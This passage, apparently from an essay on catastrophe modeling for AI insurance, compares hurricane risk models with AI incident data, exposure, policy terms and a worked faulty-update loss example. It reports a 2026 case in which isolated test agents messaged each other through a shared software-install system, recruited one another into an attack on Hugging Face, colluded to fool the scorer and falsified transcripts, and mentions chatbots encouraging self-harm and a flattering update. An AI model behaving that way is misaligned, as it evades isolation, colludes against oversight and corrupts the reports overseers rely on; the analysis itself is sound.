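| First guess (events a year) | After 3 years with no events | After 113 events in 86 years |
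|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.077 | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.0097 | 0.61 |

Clark's record of hurricane landfalls would shrink a hundredfold disagreement about the rate to about twofold, while three years without a catastrophe would leave it at 26-fold. This comparison slightly overstates hurricane modelers' advantage, since most landfalls do modest damage, but even the 61 intense hurricanes from 1900 to 1994 are enough to estimate the rate of intense hurricanes to within 13%. Insurers would need about 2,260 years of records to know the rate of a 1-in-20-year AI catastrophe as precisely as Clark knew the landfall rate.

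### What incident databases count

Smaller AI failures are common. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three public databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They labeled each incident by the kind of harm, who suffered it, where it arose and which companies were responsible, but not by its cost. Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that could be compared with their securities filings, so the databases depend heavily on journalists.

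A rising count of AI incidents can mean that AI fails more often, that more people use it or that reporters pay more attention. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes. They also note that news-based databases favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English. For chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two database entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. But some of the 2025 entries described large groups of users, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, from two to between 10,000 and 110,000.

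Trout and colleagues divided an index of incidents by an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose 3.8-fold and usage 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The decline holds in nearly every test that drops one or two data sources. It reverses when both public incident reports and lawsuits are dropped, partly because the remaining series lack data for 2023. The incident index also counts accounts that AI companies banned, and bans can rise just because the companies look harder. A lower rate of ordinary mistakes is also little evidence of a lower risk of catastrophe, since the same agents may now have access to more valuable systems.

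New reporting laws will help insurers only a little. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union requires reports of serious incidents only for certain systems, and nobody has to publish the reports. The laws in California and, from 2027, New York apply to a handful of developers. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the limit at which the three modelers above started.

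### Exposure and hidden connections

Just as a hurricane insurer needs to know a building's address and construction, an AI insurer needs to know which model, application and cloud provider a customer depends on, and what the customer's AI agents have permission to do. Customers could supply most of this when they apply for cover.

Public usage figures are a poor measure of how much companies rely on AI. The number of monthly users shows only how widely people have adopted a product. Spending on access to AI models leaves out models that companies run themselves. Counts of tokens, the units of text that models process, rise when a model reasons at greater length, even if it does no more useful work. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a rise in the share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk in securities filings, from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but insurers can't tell from a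 general warning which companies share a supplier.

Exposure can also change during a policy year. Trout and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that usage jumps when a company moves from a trial to everyday operation. Customers that use different AI models may still share a cloud provider, because three companies supply about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on.

Some connections are not on anyone's list. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had communicated by leaving messages through a shared system for installing software. About 700 of them joined the attack.

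Many of those 1,200 agents had the same kind of impossible task, and once they could communicate, they shared methods and recruited one another. This is accumulation through a link that an ordinary list of suppliers would probably have missed. An insurer that treated the agents as independent, each with a 1% chance of misbehaving, would have expected about 12 failures and regarded 25 as very unlikely. The case is a limited guide to insured losses, because only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part, and agents in a hacking test are not typical of those that handle a company's invoices.

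### Vulnerability

In Friedman's hurricane table, the peak gust alone determined the share of value destroyed. No single measure of an AI failure's strength determines the damage in the same way. In Xu and colleagues' pricing method, the most informative feature was how hard an action is to undo. Removing it cut the rank correlation of their risk score from 0.95 to 0.75, though this tests the score within their own framework, not against insurance claims.

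*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure does harm. A modeler can estimate the chance of failure from tests. Estimating the chance that a failure does harm requires records of failures that someone caught in time. Airlines have collected such records for years, but most users of AI have not.

Comparing customers can mislead too. Suppose reported harm is twice as common among customers whose agents act without human review. Some of that difference might arise because financial firms both use less review and lose more from each mistake. To explain the whole difference, a hidden factor of this kind would have to raise the likelihood of going without review and the likelihood of harm each at least 3.4-fold, according to a formula in the same paper. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that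 public databases lack agents' activity logs and details of the systems and tools involved, so these databases can't settle such questions.

Capability tests measure what an agent can do, not what it would cost a particular customer, and their scores can be wrong. In the July incident, agents worked together on ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. An insurer that sets prices or settles claims from an agent's logs would need logs that the agent cannot alter.

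### Policy terms

Deductibles and limits work the same way for AI as for wind damage, once the insurer has defined an event. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of a technology company with a $5 million limit per claim. A data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, but they count as one occurrence, so the insurer pays at most $5 million.

A loss event is harder to define when an AI agent repeats a mistake. Suppose an agent makes the same $1,000 error in 10,000 transactions, and the policy has a $100,000 per-event deductible and a $5 million limit. If the errors count as one event, the loss is $10 million and the insurer pays $5 million. If they count as 10,000 events, each loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies state what makes separate losses a single event.

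### Testing a hazard that keeps changing

Modelers could test some parts of a catastrophe model for AI separately. They could compare its list of exposures with the customers that a real outage affected, or run a faulty agent in a copy of a company's systems and measure the damage. Clark also relied on testing the parts of her model, but she could compare her simulated storms with real ones.

Later modelers had to adjust her stable probabilities for warming, but the physics that turns low pressure into wind has not changed. By contrast, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that pace it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three. An insurer can hardly treat a 2023 chatbot and a 2026 agent as the same hazard, even though task length does not measure danger.

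This makes the three-year record even weaker evidence. If the rate of catastrophes had doubled every year, three quiet years would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.7 in the latest year and 3.4 in the next. If better safeguards had halved it every year, the limits would be 0.4 and 0.2. The upper limit for the coming year is 16 times higher under the first trend than under the second, and nobody can tell from the record which trend is right. Fast change does help insurers in one way, because developers often replace flawed components before anyone exploits them.

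### A faulty update, from event to exceedance curve

Suppose an insurer with a surplus of $300 million covers 1,000 businesses that use the same AI agent. Each policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit. The developer releases an update that makes the agent corrupt its users' records, and the damage depends on how soon someone stops the agent. That could take a week, which is about how long OpenAI took in 2025 to withdraw an update that had made one of its models too flattering. All the figures below are assumptions.

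| Time until someone stops the agent | Share of such events | Customers harmed | Damage to each | Insurer pays each | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 65% | 50 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $10 million |
| One day | 25% | 200 | $600,000 | $500,000 | $100 million |
| One week | 10% | 500 | $2.1 million | $2 million | $1 billion |

The average event costs the insurer $131.5 million. To draw the exceedance curve, the modeler also needs to know how often faulty updates occur. The next table compares a rate of one every fifty years with a rate of one every five. The chance of three years without a faulty update is 94% at the lower rate and 55% at the higher, so three such years would favor the lower rate by only 1.7 to 1.

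| Largest loss in a year is at least | Chance if one update in 50 years | Return period | Chance if one update in 5 years | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.0% | 50 years | 18% | 5.5 years |
| $100 million | 0.7% | 143 years | 6.8% | 15 years |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 500 years | 2.0% | 50 years |

A tenfold increase in the frequency of failures raises the 1-in-100-year loss from $10 million to $1 billion and changes several decisions, because the loss at that return period then comes from the worst kind of failure instead of the mildest.

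| Decision | One update in 50 years | One update in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest break-even charge per customer | $2,630 a year | $26,300 a year |
| Is the surplus enough for a 1-in-200-year loss? | Yes, the loss is $100 million | No, the loss is $1 billion |
| Average yearly payout on $700 million of reinsurance above $300 million | $1.4 million | $14 million |
| Spend $5 million a year to halve all these losses? | No, it saves $1.3 million | Yes, it saves $13 million |
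| Could the insurer survive a week-long failure without reinsurance? | No | No |

At either frequency, an insurer that wants to survive a week-long failure without reinsurance must cover fewer than 300 businesses that use this agent, or lower its limits. Week-long failures are a tenth of the events but account for 76% of the average loss, also at either frequency.

### The case for modeling anyway

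Insurers who refuse to estimate a frequency still imply one when they set a price. If this insurer charged each customer $5,000 a year to cover faulty updates, it would lose money if such updates occurred more than once in 26 years. With a model, its managers can at least see that assumption and argue about it. Clark defended her hurricane model on similar grounds.

The insurer can also use the model to decide what to find out next. If the share of faulty updates that go unnoticed for a week fell from 10% to 2%, and the share stopped within an hour rose from 65% to 73%, the average event would cost $52 million instead of $131.5 million. Small failures happen often, so companies can use them to learn how quickly they catch faulty updates, without waiting for a catastrophe. To fill in the first table, the insurer also has to count how many of its customers use the same agent. That count shows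 how much exposure it has accumulated, however often failures happen.

Trout and colleagues offer nuclear power plant insurance as a precedent. By the 1970s, American insurers were rating the risk of nuclear accidents accurately with very little data, which they credit partly to the insurers' engineers and inspections. The precedent supports technical inspection more than it supports estimating how often AI losses will occur, because a reactor design stays in use for decades. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of developing a technology, using it and learning from the results at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents.

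### The case against

A model would turn a guess about frequency into a 1-in-200-year loss that looks like a measurement. In the example, the capital requirement could be wrong by a factor of ten even if every assumption except the frequency were right. Hurricane models also disagree, but the four models' results for the same Texas property differed by less than a factor of two.

Insurers would also have reasons to choose the lower frequency, which lets the company in the example sell cheap policies and pass a 1-in-200-year capital test. With the higher frequency, it needs far more capital or reinsurance. A regulator could not refute the lower figure from three quiet years. Underwriters may already be too optimistic. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters considered their customers' management of AI risk adequate. In another survey, only one business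 in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers bury damaging information to avoid lawsuits, which would deprive modelers of the data they most need.

The largest losses would exceed what private insurers can pay. An insurer with $300 million to pay claims fails whether its share of a disaster is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an accurate estimate of the larger loss, and the public would bear most of the difference.

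These objections apply mainly to using the model to set prices and capital, where the frequency matters most. A regulator could reduce the temptation by setting the frequency itself, publishing it as an assumption, and requiring every insurer to also calculate its losses at ten times that rate.
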